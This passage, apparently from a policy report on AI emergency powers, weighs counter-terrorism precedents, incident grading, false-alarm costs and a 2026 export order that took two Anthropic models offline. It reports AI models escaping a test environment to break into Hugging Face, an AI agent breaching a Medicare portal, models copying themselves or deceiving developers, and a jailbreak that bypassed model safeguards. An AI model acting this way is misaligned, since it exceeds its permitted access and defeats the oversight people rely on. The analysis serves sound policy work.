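The delayed-notice warrant may point to the missing mechanism by which crisis powers persist. The people it affects are mostly drug suspects, who have few political allies and often don't learn of the search until months later. Police find it useful and judges almost always approve it, so nobody with influence has much reason to object. Posner and Vermeule could answer that if police, judges and voters are all content, the lasting power is good policy that was introduced in a crisis. That may be true of secret searches in drug cases, but it would still be better for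 a legislature to decide the question openly, on evidence about drug cases, than to settle it while responding to hijackings.

All five examples are well known because somebody complained about them. Nobody seems to have listed every power that governments adopted after 2001 and followed each one to see how it ended. The examples therefore show that powers can spread, and how, but they give no reliable estimate of how often. Emergency powers probably do tend to spread when officials can use them with few resources, out of public view and on unpopular people, but this is much less certain for other powers.

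### Hall's refusal to widen the definition

In July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, murdered three young girls at a dance class in Southport, England, and tried to kill others. He owned an al-Qaeda manual, but prosecutors found no evidence that he had killed to advance a cause, so legally the attack was not terrorism. Many people found this absurd. The prime minister spoke of violence "clearly intended to terrorise", and the government asked Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, whether the law should change.

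In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, Hall (2025) advised against widening the legal definition of terrorism. British law defines terrorism as using or threatening serious violence or certain other serious harms, including serious disruption of an electronic system. The act must aim to influence a government or intimidate the public, and must be for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Rudakubana's attack did not meet the requirement for a cause.

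Hall argued that people misunderstand the purpose of the definition of terrorism, which is to unlock special powers to intervene early. It does not mark out the worst crimes, since serial killings and the abuse of children by gangs are not terrorism. He compared it to "a tugboat pulling a container ship that gets heavier every year", because a small change to the definition affects all the offences, investigative powers and official duties that depend on it.

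He set out some of what would change if extreme violence counted as terrorism even without a cause. Police could hold many more suspects for up to 14 days before charging them, and people who shared violent war footage could be prosecuted for encouraging terrorism. Officers would have to treat almost every multiple killing as possible terrorism until they knew the motive. Dropping the requirement for a cause altogether would extend the definition to gangland extortion and football hooliganism, and someone who offered hacking for hire could be guilty of encouraging terrorism. Foreign governments might become less willing to share intelligence if they thought Britain had stretched the definition. Families of murder victims would ask why the security service had not been watching the killer, and the service would have to divert people to answer them.

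Hall also found a gap in the law. Two people who agree to commit a massacre are guilty of conspiracy, and someone who prepares an act of terrorism alone is guilty of a terrorism offence. But someone who plans a massacre alone, without an ideological cause, commits no crime by planning it. If police raided a house and found handwritten plans, they might be unable to charge the writer. Hall recommended a new offence in the ordinary criminal law. Hello Rayo's *New offence over planning mass killings recommended following Southport murders* reports that it would cover anyone who intends to kill two or more people and makes any preparation to do so, and would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

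The government accepted his advice on the definition the day he published it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 13th March 2025* (2025). In its *Oral statement to Parliament* on the later public inquiry into the attack, the UK government promised to legislate for the new offence "as soon as parliamentary time allows".

The new offence also has risks. Hall accepted that such offences depend on police, prosecutors and juries correctly judging what a person intended, and that only a tiny fraction of the young people who boast online about violence ever act. But a defendant would still get an ordinary trial, and a mistake about one fantasist would not change the law for everyone suspected of terrorism.

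### What AI policy can borrow

Hall's method suits AI well. When an alarming case falls outside the definition of a catastrophic threat, legislators can find and close the specific gap in ordinary law without changing the emergency threshold. His tugboat example also shows a risk in drafting. If a statute used the same definition for incident reports and shutdown orders, widening it to collect more reports would also let officials shut down models in more cases. Separate definitions would avoid this.

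The court reports on delayed-notice warrants exist because Congress in 2005 required judges to record the offence in each request. Without that rule, nobody outside the government could have known that terrorism accounted for 51 of the 11,129 requests. At almost no cost, a law on AI emergencies could require officials to record what harm they feared each time they used a power, and later whether the threat was real. The Strasbourg judgment is relevant to what should trigger such powers, because letting officials use a power whenever it seems helpful puts almost no limit on them.

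A new AI emergency unit would probably draw investigators away from online fraud and hacking, because few people understand both computers and criminal evidence, and many of those who do now work on these crimes. A government that sets up such a unit should protect a minimum number of fraud posts and publish the number of fraud cases opened each year.

Mueller and Stewart's figures do not apply to AI because they rest on decades of data about terrorist attacks, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes. AI systems are also improving quickly, while terrorists' abilities changed little. The break-even formula still works with other numbers. Suppose an AI emergency office cost $500 million a year and removed 10% of the risk. It would break even if AI catastrophes would otherwise cost an average of $5 billion a year, for example through a one in 200 annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster.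 That threshold is much lower than the $167 billion a year that American homeland security needed. However, the office would also have to count the losses from any model it wrongly shut down.

A shutdown order could hardly spread as quietly as the search warrants did, because the company and its customers would complain. Powers used out of public view, such as private requests to stop a line of research or access to users' conversations with AI models, are more likely to spread. Officials might first obtain those conversations to look for someone planning a biological attack. They would soon find that people also ask models about drugs, tax and immigration. Unless the law limited which offences they could search for, a power meant for a handful of cases a year could become a routine tool of criminal investigation.

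## Telling a crime from an emergency while it unfolds

The fourth premise of the two-track argument is that officials can tell a crime from a catastrophe in time. The proposal requires only that they sort cases well enough to send each one to the right people, and move a case up or down as they learn more. They cannot always tell the two apart with confidence on the first day. NotPetya, the destructive program of 2017, displayed a demand for $300 in Bitcoin, so at first it looked like ordinary ransomware.

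### Two scales for grading cyber incidents

Cyber agencies already sort incidents this way. Since 2018 Britain's NCSC and police have used six categories:

| Category | What it covers | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. National cyber emergency | Sustained disruption of essential services or harm to national security, with severe economic or social consequences or deaths | Ministers, with the NCSC coordinating |
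| 2. Highly significant | Serious effects on central government, essential services, the economy or much of the population | NCSC |
| 3. Significant | Serious effects on a large organization or local government, or considerable risk to essential services | NCSC |
| 4. Substantial | Serious effects on a medium-sized organization, or considerable risk to a large one | NCSC or police |
| 5. Moderate | An attack on a small organization, or considerable risk to a medium-sized one | Police |
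| 6. Localized | An attack on an individual, or early signs of one on a smaller organization | Local police |

Police therefore handle the bottom two levels, as Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks* describes, and a case reaches ministers only near the top. The grade depends on the actual or threatened damage, not on who the attacker is or whether they used AI, which investigators may not know for weeks.

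In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports, gave support in 337 cases and rated 80 as nationally significant, meaning category 3 or above (Constantin 2026, *NCSC annual review*). In the previous year, it received 1,727 reports, gave support in 429 cases and rated 204 as nationally significant (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK*). Of those 204, none was in category 1, 18 were in category 2 and 186 were in category 3. The fall from 204 to 80 is hard to interpret. It came before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC noticed from September 2026, and a change in how the agency counts or accepts cases might explain part of it.

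New Zealand grades incidents on a similar scale and publishes counts for the lower levels too. Its NCSC recorded 1,131 incidents in the last quarter of 2025, of which 887 were in the lowest category, four were in the third-highest and none were in the top two (*Quarter four cyber security insights 2025*). In the next quarter it recorded three in the second-highest category, the first at that level since 2021–22 (*Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents*, 2026). An official who answers these reports will see hundreds of trivial cases for every serious one and may never see the worst kind.

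An attack is not an emergency just because a hostile government is behind it. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that states were behind about three-quarters of them. Most of the infrastructure incidents were probably not nationally significant, since the agency gave that rating to only 80 incidents of any kind in a largely overlapping year. Police have little hope of arresting state-backed attackers, but responders can still expel them and repair the system as they would after any other intrusion.

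The United States adopted its own scale in 2016 to accompany a presidential directive on cyber incidents. It runs from level 0, for an unsubstantiated or inconsequential event, to level 5, "emergency". A level 3 incident is likely to have a demonstrable effect on public safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties or public confidence, and a level 4 incident is likely to have a significant effect. A level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or American lives. Level 5 fits the idea of a catastrophic threat better than the top British level does because it covers harm that has not yet happened, but it is looser because it doesn't specify a number of lives.

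The directive divides the response into three simultaneous jobs. The FBI investigates the attacker, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim, and the national intelligence director's office supplies intelligence. At level 3 and above, the agencies form a joint group to coordinate. So the police keep a case when it becomes an emergency, and other agencies join them. This weakens the objection that officials must choose at the outset between treating an incident as a crime and treating it as an emergency, and will often choose wrongly.

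A high grade on either scale brings in more senior people but gives nobody new legal powers, so officials can grade a doubtful case high and lower it the next day with little disruption. If a high grade automatically shut down a model, each mistake would be very disruptive.

### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

The following numbers are invented, to show how the costs add up. Let *C* be the cost of shutting down a model, *L* the loss from a catastrophe, *e* the share of that loss that a shutdown would avert, and *p* the probability that the threat is real. The order costs *C* whether or not the threat is real, and it saves *e* × *L* if it is. Shutting down the model is therefore worth it when:

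*p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*)

This rule is stricter than one that assumes an order always works and counts its cost only when the alarm was false. If a shutdown costs $2 billion and would avert half the damage from a $500 billion catastrophe, *p* need only exceed 2 / 250, or 0.8%.

Suppose officials receive 10,000 reports a year and one of them is a real catastrophic threat. This volume is plausible. From July to September 2026, British organizations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the data protection regulator, a quarterly record, and 4,604 data security incidents of every kind, including emails sent to the wrong person (Martin, 2026, *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator*). Suppose the officials also have a good screening test that flags 90% of real threats and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest.

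The test flags about 100 harmless cases a year and, on average, 0.9 real ones. The chance that any one flagged case is real is about 0.9%, just above the threshold, so under the rule officials order a shutdown every time. They issue about 101 orders a year at a cost of $202 billion and avert an average of $225 billion in losses, for an expected net gain of $23 billion. But nearly all the orders, about two a week, are needless. The gain would also become a loss if the real threat came every two years instead of every year, because the policy would then avert only about $113 billion a year for almost the same cost.

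Requiring a second, equally accurate and independent check before any shutdown helps much more than adjusting the threshold. So does starting with a cheap, reversible step, such as suspending the accounts involved. Suppose a suspension costs $1 million and averts a fifth of the loss, and a shutdown after a suspension averts half of the remaining loss.

| Policy | Shutdowns a year | Cost | Average loss averted | Net gain |
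|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down on the first alarm | 101 | $202 billion | $225 billion | $23 billion |
| Shut down only if a second check agrees | 1.8 | $3.6 billion | $203 billion | $199 billion |
| Suspend accounts on the first alarm, never shut down | 0 | $0.1 billion | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Suspend on the first alarm, shut down if a second check agrees | 1.8 | $3.7 billion | $252 billion | $248 billion |

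Adding the second check removes 99 of the 100 false alarms but lowers the share of real threats caught from 90% to 81%. It also takes time, but even if the delay halved the harm a shutdown could prevent, the second policy would still gain about $98 billion.

A second check is more useful when it is independent of the first. Two agencies that read the same report from the same company effectively provide one check. If the second check repeated the first one's mistake in half of the false alarms, officials would still issue about 51 shutdown orders a year, and the second policy's gain would fall to about $100 billion. A useful second check draws on different evidence. If the first alarm came from a chat log, for example, the second check could use a laboratory's record of what someone ordered.

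The table leaves out the harm of using mild steps too freely. With these numbers, it would be worth suspending the accounts in all 10,000 reports, and an agency that reasoned this way would soon be suspending people on almost no evidence. Account holders therefore need a quick way to appeal. Some cases also have no account to suspend, such as when a thief has already copied a model's weights or when someone uses an open-weight model. In those cases, the nearest equivalent may be to ask a company that rents out computing power to cut off one customer.

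### Criteria for escalating an AI incident

Cyber scales do not cover everything that can go wrong with AI. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up criteria for AI incidents by borrowing from public health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety, and then tried them on ten incidents. The criteria work as a sequence of questions:

1. Did AI help to cause the incident?
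2. Do existing rules put it out of scope, as some do for military uses?
3. Did it involve help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of model weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once, even if no harm has yet happened.
4. Does it share a root cause with recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and is the harm severe or catastrophic?
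6. Is it spreading across borders, so that containing it needs several countries?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that will affect others?
8. If it was a near miss, did it expose a weakness that other systems share?

Gomez and colleagues sorted the ten incidents into three groups. They escalated five, meaning that governments need to coordinate internationally, a much milder step than switching a model off. They marked two as alerts, meaning that governments should share information, and discarded three because they needed no international response.

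The decision to escalate does not depend on intent, which investigators can rarely establish at the start. Under the World Health Organization's rules, for example, countries must report a case of smallpox whether the outbreak is natural or deliberate. This matters for the two-track proposal because criminal law depends on intent, which can be the basis for deciding whom to prosecute but is a poor basis for deciding how fast to move.

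The discarded cases show the limits of asking first whether AI was a cause. In one, an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, nobody had confirmed that AI played any part. That uncertainty is a good reason not to act against a model, but it does not justify a slower police response. In another, the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI had seen a warning sign, but its model was not a cause.

Two of the escalated cases do not fit an emergency power either. Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without consent at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. OpenAI disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single interaction met the threshold for severe harm, so Gomez and colleagues escalated these cases only by grouping the interactions. For continuous harm, they recommend a method from banking, in which a firm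 tracks its usual fraud losses and raises the alarm when they rise abnormally. The method would also suit routine AI-enabled crime. A jump from ten to fifty reported breaches a day, as in Japan in October 2026, would set off the alarm without anyone having to call it a catastrophe.

The same team designed the criteria, picked the ten incidents to cover different risks, and judged them. Their test can therefore help find where criteria fail, but it cannot show how often officials would misjudge a case.

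### Two break-ins that nobody intended

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, began when OpenAI models left their test environment, and it prompted the AI Kill Switch Act. In June, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

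If a person had done the same things on purpose, both would plainly have been crimes. The main American hacking offence requires someone to access a computer intentionally without permission, and a model is not a person a court can try. An engineer who knew that a model was likely to break into outside systems, and ran it anyway, might be guilty. Without such an engineer, the company is probably not guilty either, because American federal law generally bases a company's guilt on crimes by its employees. Under Australian federal law, a court can also attribute intent to a company whose corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence, so prosecutors might be able to argue this if OpenAI had ignored earlier warnings. The case would still be difficult and would take years.

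Civil law fits better because a company can be liable for carelessness without intending anything. Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable developer would have isolated its test properly. It would have to prove its losses, and courts in many American states restrict claims for purely financial loss caused by negligence. The Medicare breach also raises the question of whether the portal's operator had secured it well enough. In both cases the damages might be small compared with the harm that could have happened. To address this, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts hold developers liable even without carelessness. Courts would also add punitive damages when a modest harm showed that the developer had risked a much larger one that it could never have paid for.

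Judging by what the companies and governments disclosed, neither incident met the definition of a catastrophic threat, because nobody died and the reported damage was far below $1 billion. But the Hugging Face case would have looked worse to its security staff in the first hours. They would have seen a capable intruder of unknown origin in a service that many other companies rely on, so harm could have spread to many systems at once. A prudent official would have treated it as a possible emergency until someone identified the intruder.

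The most valuable step at that point was a phone call from OpenAI, because OpenAI knew what its models were doing, or could find out, and could stop the test. An order against the whole model would have added little and cut off its other users, if it had any. If OpenAI had been unable to stop the models, or had refused, the case for an order would have been strong. So the same break-in can be an accident or an emergency depending on whether someone can end it quickly, and officials can find that out much sooner than they can determine who is to blame.

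Loss of control is also a better trigger than harm. Under the criteria that Gomez and colleagues proposed, a developer's loss of control is enough for immediate escalation, so both cases would probably have been escalated immediately despite their minor effects. That seems right for sharing information but too much for emergency powers.

### How soon a developer must report

No criteria can work until officials hear about the incident. The rules give developers very different amounts of time:

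| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| New York RAISE Act as amended | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
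| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Incidents covered by the bill | 15 days |

News of the Medicare breach took about three months to reach the government, so any of these deadlines would have been an improvement. But the deadlines run from when the developer discovers the incident or concludes that it has happened, so a company that does not watch its agents closely learns of incidents late and can lawfully report them late. The deadlines therefore work only with a duty to monitor, which belongs in standing rules.

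The definition of a reportable incident may matter more than the reporting deadline. SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have qualified. Gomez and colleagues found the same weakness in the provision on stolen weights, and noted that only one of SB 53's triggers, a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, works without confirmed harm. The EU's AI Act also mostly requires harm to have happened. Waiting for harm works poorly for a danger like stolen weights, because the developer sees the theft but not what the thief does next, and the people who later see the harm do not know where it came from. The EU's code comes closer to solving this because its five-day rule covers a breach itself.

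Reports written to meet short deadlines are often wrong, and writing them takes engineers away from fixing the problem. European cybersecurity law therefore requires essential services to send only a brief warning within 24 hours, followed by a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. AI laws could copy this schedule. Even 24 hours would be too slow for a fast-spreading attack like NotPetya, so officials and developers also need each other's phone numbers and some practice with emergency calls. The longer deadlines are mainly useful for finding patterns, such as three developers reporting the same kind of escape within a month.

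### The wall between detectives and intelligence officers

Grading also fails if the people who hold different parts of the evidence cannot combine them. The best-known example is "the wall" between intelligence investigators and prosecutors in the United States. A 1978 law let a special court authorize surveillance of suspected foreign agents without the evidence of crime that an ordinary wiretap needs. Judges and government lawyers worried that prosecutors would use these easier orders to build ordinary criminal cases, and in 1995 the Justice Department issued rules restricting contact between the two groups. Over time, many FBI staff came to believe that the wall, as they called it, forbade almost any sharing, even between agents in the same office.

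According to the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, the CIA learned in January 2000 that Khalid al-Mihdhar, who had attended a meeting of al-Qaeda members in Malaysia, had an American visa. It did not put him on the watch list until late August 2001. The FBI then began to look for him as an intelligence matter. A New York agent working on the criminal investigation of al-Qaeda's attack on the warship USS *Cole* asked to join the search, but headquarters refused because of the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations. The agent wrote back on 29 August that "someday someone will die". Thirteen days later, al-Mihdhar was one of the hijackers who flew an airliner into the Pentagon.

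The commission found that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, which did not prevent the agent from searching. It thought a larger and different search might have found al-Mihdhar but could not be sure. Congress lowered the wall in the PATRIOT Act in October 2001, and an appeals court upheld the change the following year.

The wall is awkward for supporters of two tracks because officials built it for a similar purpose, to stop a special power from spreading into ordinary policing, and it then helped to hide a catastrophe. A two-track system for AI could make the same mistake if an emergency office and a fraud squad did not share their files. The early signs of a catastrophic threat will often be crimes. Police in several prefectures had received fraud and kidnapping complaints about Aum Shinrikyo long before anyone tested the soil near its compound. With AI, a bank might notice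 the fraud that pays for a weapon, a developer the questions about how to make it, and a DNA supplier the order.

The safeguard should therefore restrict powers but let agencies share information fairly freely. Detectives should be able to tell the emergency office anything that suggests a catastrophic threat. Sharing in the other direction needs more care. If the emergency office obtained users' conversations with a model, the law could let it pass on evidence of a planned murder but not of a minor drug offence. Such a rule has to be simple enough for a tired official to apply correctly, because confusion about the information-sharing rules did more damage in 2001 than the rules themselves.

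More sharing can also worsen the false-alarm problem. If every bank and developer forwarded everything unusual, 10,000 reports might become 100,000, with no more real threats among them. Sharing helps when it adds a different kind of evidence about a case someone is already examining.

### Deciding in advance who acts

Officials sort cases faster if they have already settled who is responsible for each kind. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (August 2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues argue that governments should stop trying to rank AI threats by likelihood, because experts' forecasts differ too widely. They cite the UK, where pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020 and the plans that followed did not allow for a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

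Their alternative is to imagine a wide range of crises and work out what a government would need to be able to do in each. They use four classes of crisis: biological attack, cyberattack, loss of control and the concentration of power in a few hands. Within each class they vary three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, which gives eight scenarios per class. They then list capabilities, each one an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each capability in each scenario, raters judge whether the capability applies, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it. They also score how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others.

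One example is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. A government can work out who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal power would let it reach the company renting out the computers, even if it doesn't know how likely this scenario is. If officials can't answer these questions beforehand, they are unlikely to answer them in the first hour of a crisis.

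The pilot results are thin because the team did all the rating itself, covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and rated none more than twice. Mengesha and colleagues say they treat the rankings as tentative. Two findings are still worth testing with more raters. Bringing the right institutions together was useful under almost every strategy a government might choose, but it was decisive in only 4% of scenarios. Containing a deployed model was decisive in 32%, the highest share of any capability. A government could reasonably build the capacity to bring institutions together now, since it is cheap and does little harm, and prepare to contain deployed models in case that is needed.

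The other finding is that existing institutions could partly handle the biological and cyber scenarios without special preparation, but were much less ready for loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. In such a case, a legal power to order a shutdown is of limited use if the government has nobody who can check that the developer has stopped the model.

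## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic had to take both offline for everyone. No American law gave officials an emergency power over AI models, so they used export controls, which usually govern sales of goods such as advanced chips.

### The "supply chain risk" label

Anthropic and the government were already in court over a contract. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Defense Department wanted Anthropic's model Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but still refused to allow Claude's use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

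On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to back down. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models as essential to national security. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with the company. The formal designation followed within days and was the first given to a US business.

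The court ruled on 27 August that the label and the bans were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government had denied the company a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. This later ruling did not concern export controls, but the label affected how people interpreted the June order from the start.

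### From the executive order to the shutdown

On 2 June Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order is close to a two-track policy with a voluntary middle tier. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing laws on hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud. It also gave agencies 60 days to design a framework through which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other partners received them. The order states that this part does not authorize compulsory licensing, and it creates no emergency power.

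That framework did not yet exist when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so it offered Mythos 5 only to selected organizations that defend important software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had extra filters to block dangerous hacking requests. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

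Some officials were already worried about who could use Mythos. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had approved a list of 111 organizations, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Before Fable's launch, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls.

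The order's immediate cause came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak of Fable 5, and on 11 June the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

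The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including foreign citizens living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for all customers.

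Talks in Washington had stalled by the following Tuesday but then resumed. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement, but only for Mythos 5. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### Why lawyers called the order new

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses these letters to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The bureau has often used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

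Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives two legal grounds for the order. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

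Both grounds apply only to an export or a similar transfer. American rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. An engineer who gives a foreign colleague the weights of a controlled model could plausibly be making one.

Ordinary users of Fable 5 send questions and get answers, but they never receive the weights, which stay on the servers of Anthropic or its cloud partners. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power.

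Commerce had two possible arguments. First, the rules define technology as information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count as technology. Second, foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the second argument weak because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can work backwards from the program to its source code.

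The order's geographical reach is harder to defend. A risk involving Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify a ban that covers a Canadian lawyer or a German hospital. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says that the order, unlike the supply chain label, had at least a plausible legal framework, but that a blanket ban would depend on showing that Anthropic's filters did not work. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

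### How dangerous the jailbreak was

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the jailbreak had made a cyber weapon usable. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. Another official told Axios that rival models did not pose the same threat because none had reached Mythos's level. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported an official's view that the models should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks.

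Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had exposed a few minor, already known software flaws. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

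Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which belongs to the department that issued the order, tested Fable's safeguards and considered both the old and new versions extraordinarily strong.

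The two accounts differ partly because Anthropic was describing what the jailbreak had produced, while officials worried about what it might lead to. Only safeguards kept Mythos's hacking ability from Fable's users, so any weakness in them was a reason to look for a larger one. But testers had already spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic says none of them had found one.

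### The order measured by the seven elements

Of the seven elements of an emergency power, the June order clearly had only two.

| Element | The June order | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Risk that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models, with no supporting facts given | In part |
| Decision-maker | The commerce secretary | Yes |
| Scope | Two named models; every foreign national worldwide | Yes, though far wider than the trigger |
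| Duration | Until the department revised or withdrew it | No end date |
| Review | A licence application to the same department, or a lawsuit | Weak |
| Compensation | None | No |
| Reporting | No duty to publish the order or the evidence | No |

The public learned the wording of the letter from journalists. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House put twelve questions to Lutnick in a separate letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process of consultation and public notice in the 2018 Act. They also asked what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same, what Anthropic had to do to regain access, and who would decide. A properly designed power would have settled most of these questions before anyone used it.

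Judicial review was weak partly because Congress exempted decisions under that Act from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. A company can still claim that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, but those claims are harder to win than a claim that officials ignored the evidence.

### The lawsuit, the costs and the concessions

Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued on 23 June. Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act, and The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion dropped the case, *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a page from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented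 it. No judge ruled on whether using a model remotely is an export. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide whether it was lawful.

Legion was one of many customers. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, although the model had been out for only three days and the company's older models stayed online. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the total loss. Allied countries also lost tools they were using for cyber defence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For the first two weeks, the order also barred Anthropic's foreign engineers from the models, although some of them might have helped repair the safeguards.

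The order also weakened the government's credibility. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reported speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic because of the earlier label. Hegseth encouraged that suspicion by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. This does not establish that Lutnick had the same motive, and Amazon's warning gave him a reason unrelated to the Pentagon dispute. But the dispute made Anthropic an especially poor target for officials who wanted other companies to trust their judgement about a secret threat.

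On 26 June OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it did so at the government's request and called this a short-term step. One person told Axios that the Anthropic letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime". The letter came ten days after an executive order that had disclaimed compulsory licensing. That disclaimer covered only the order's own framework, so Lutnick did not violate it by using a different law.

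The government did obtain some safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless programming requests. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and to tell them about serious jailbreaks. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft scale has four criteria:

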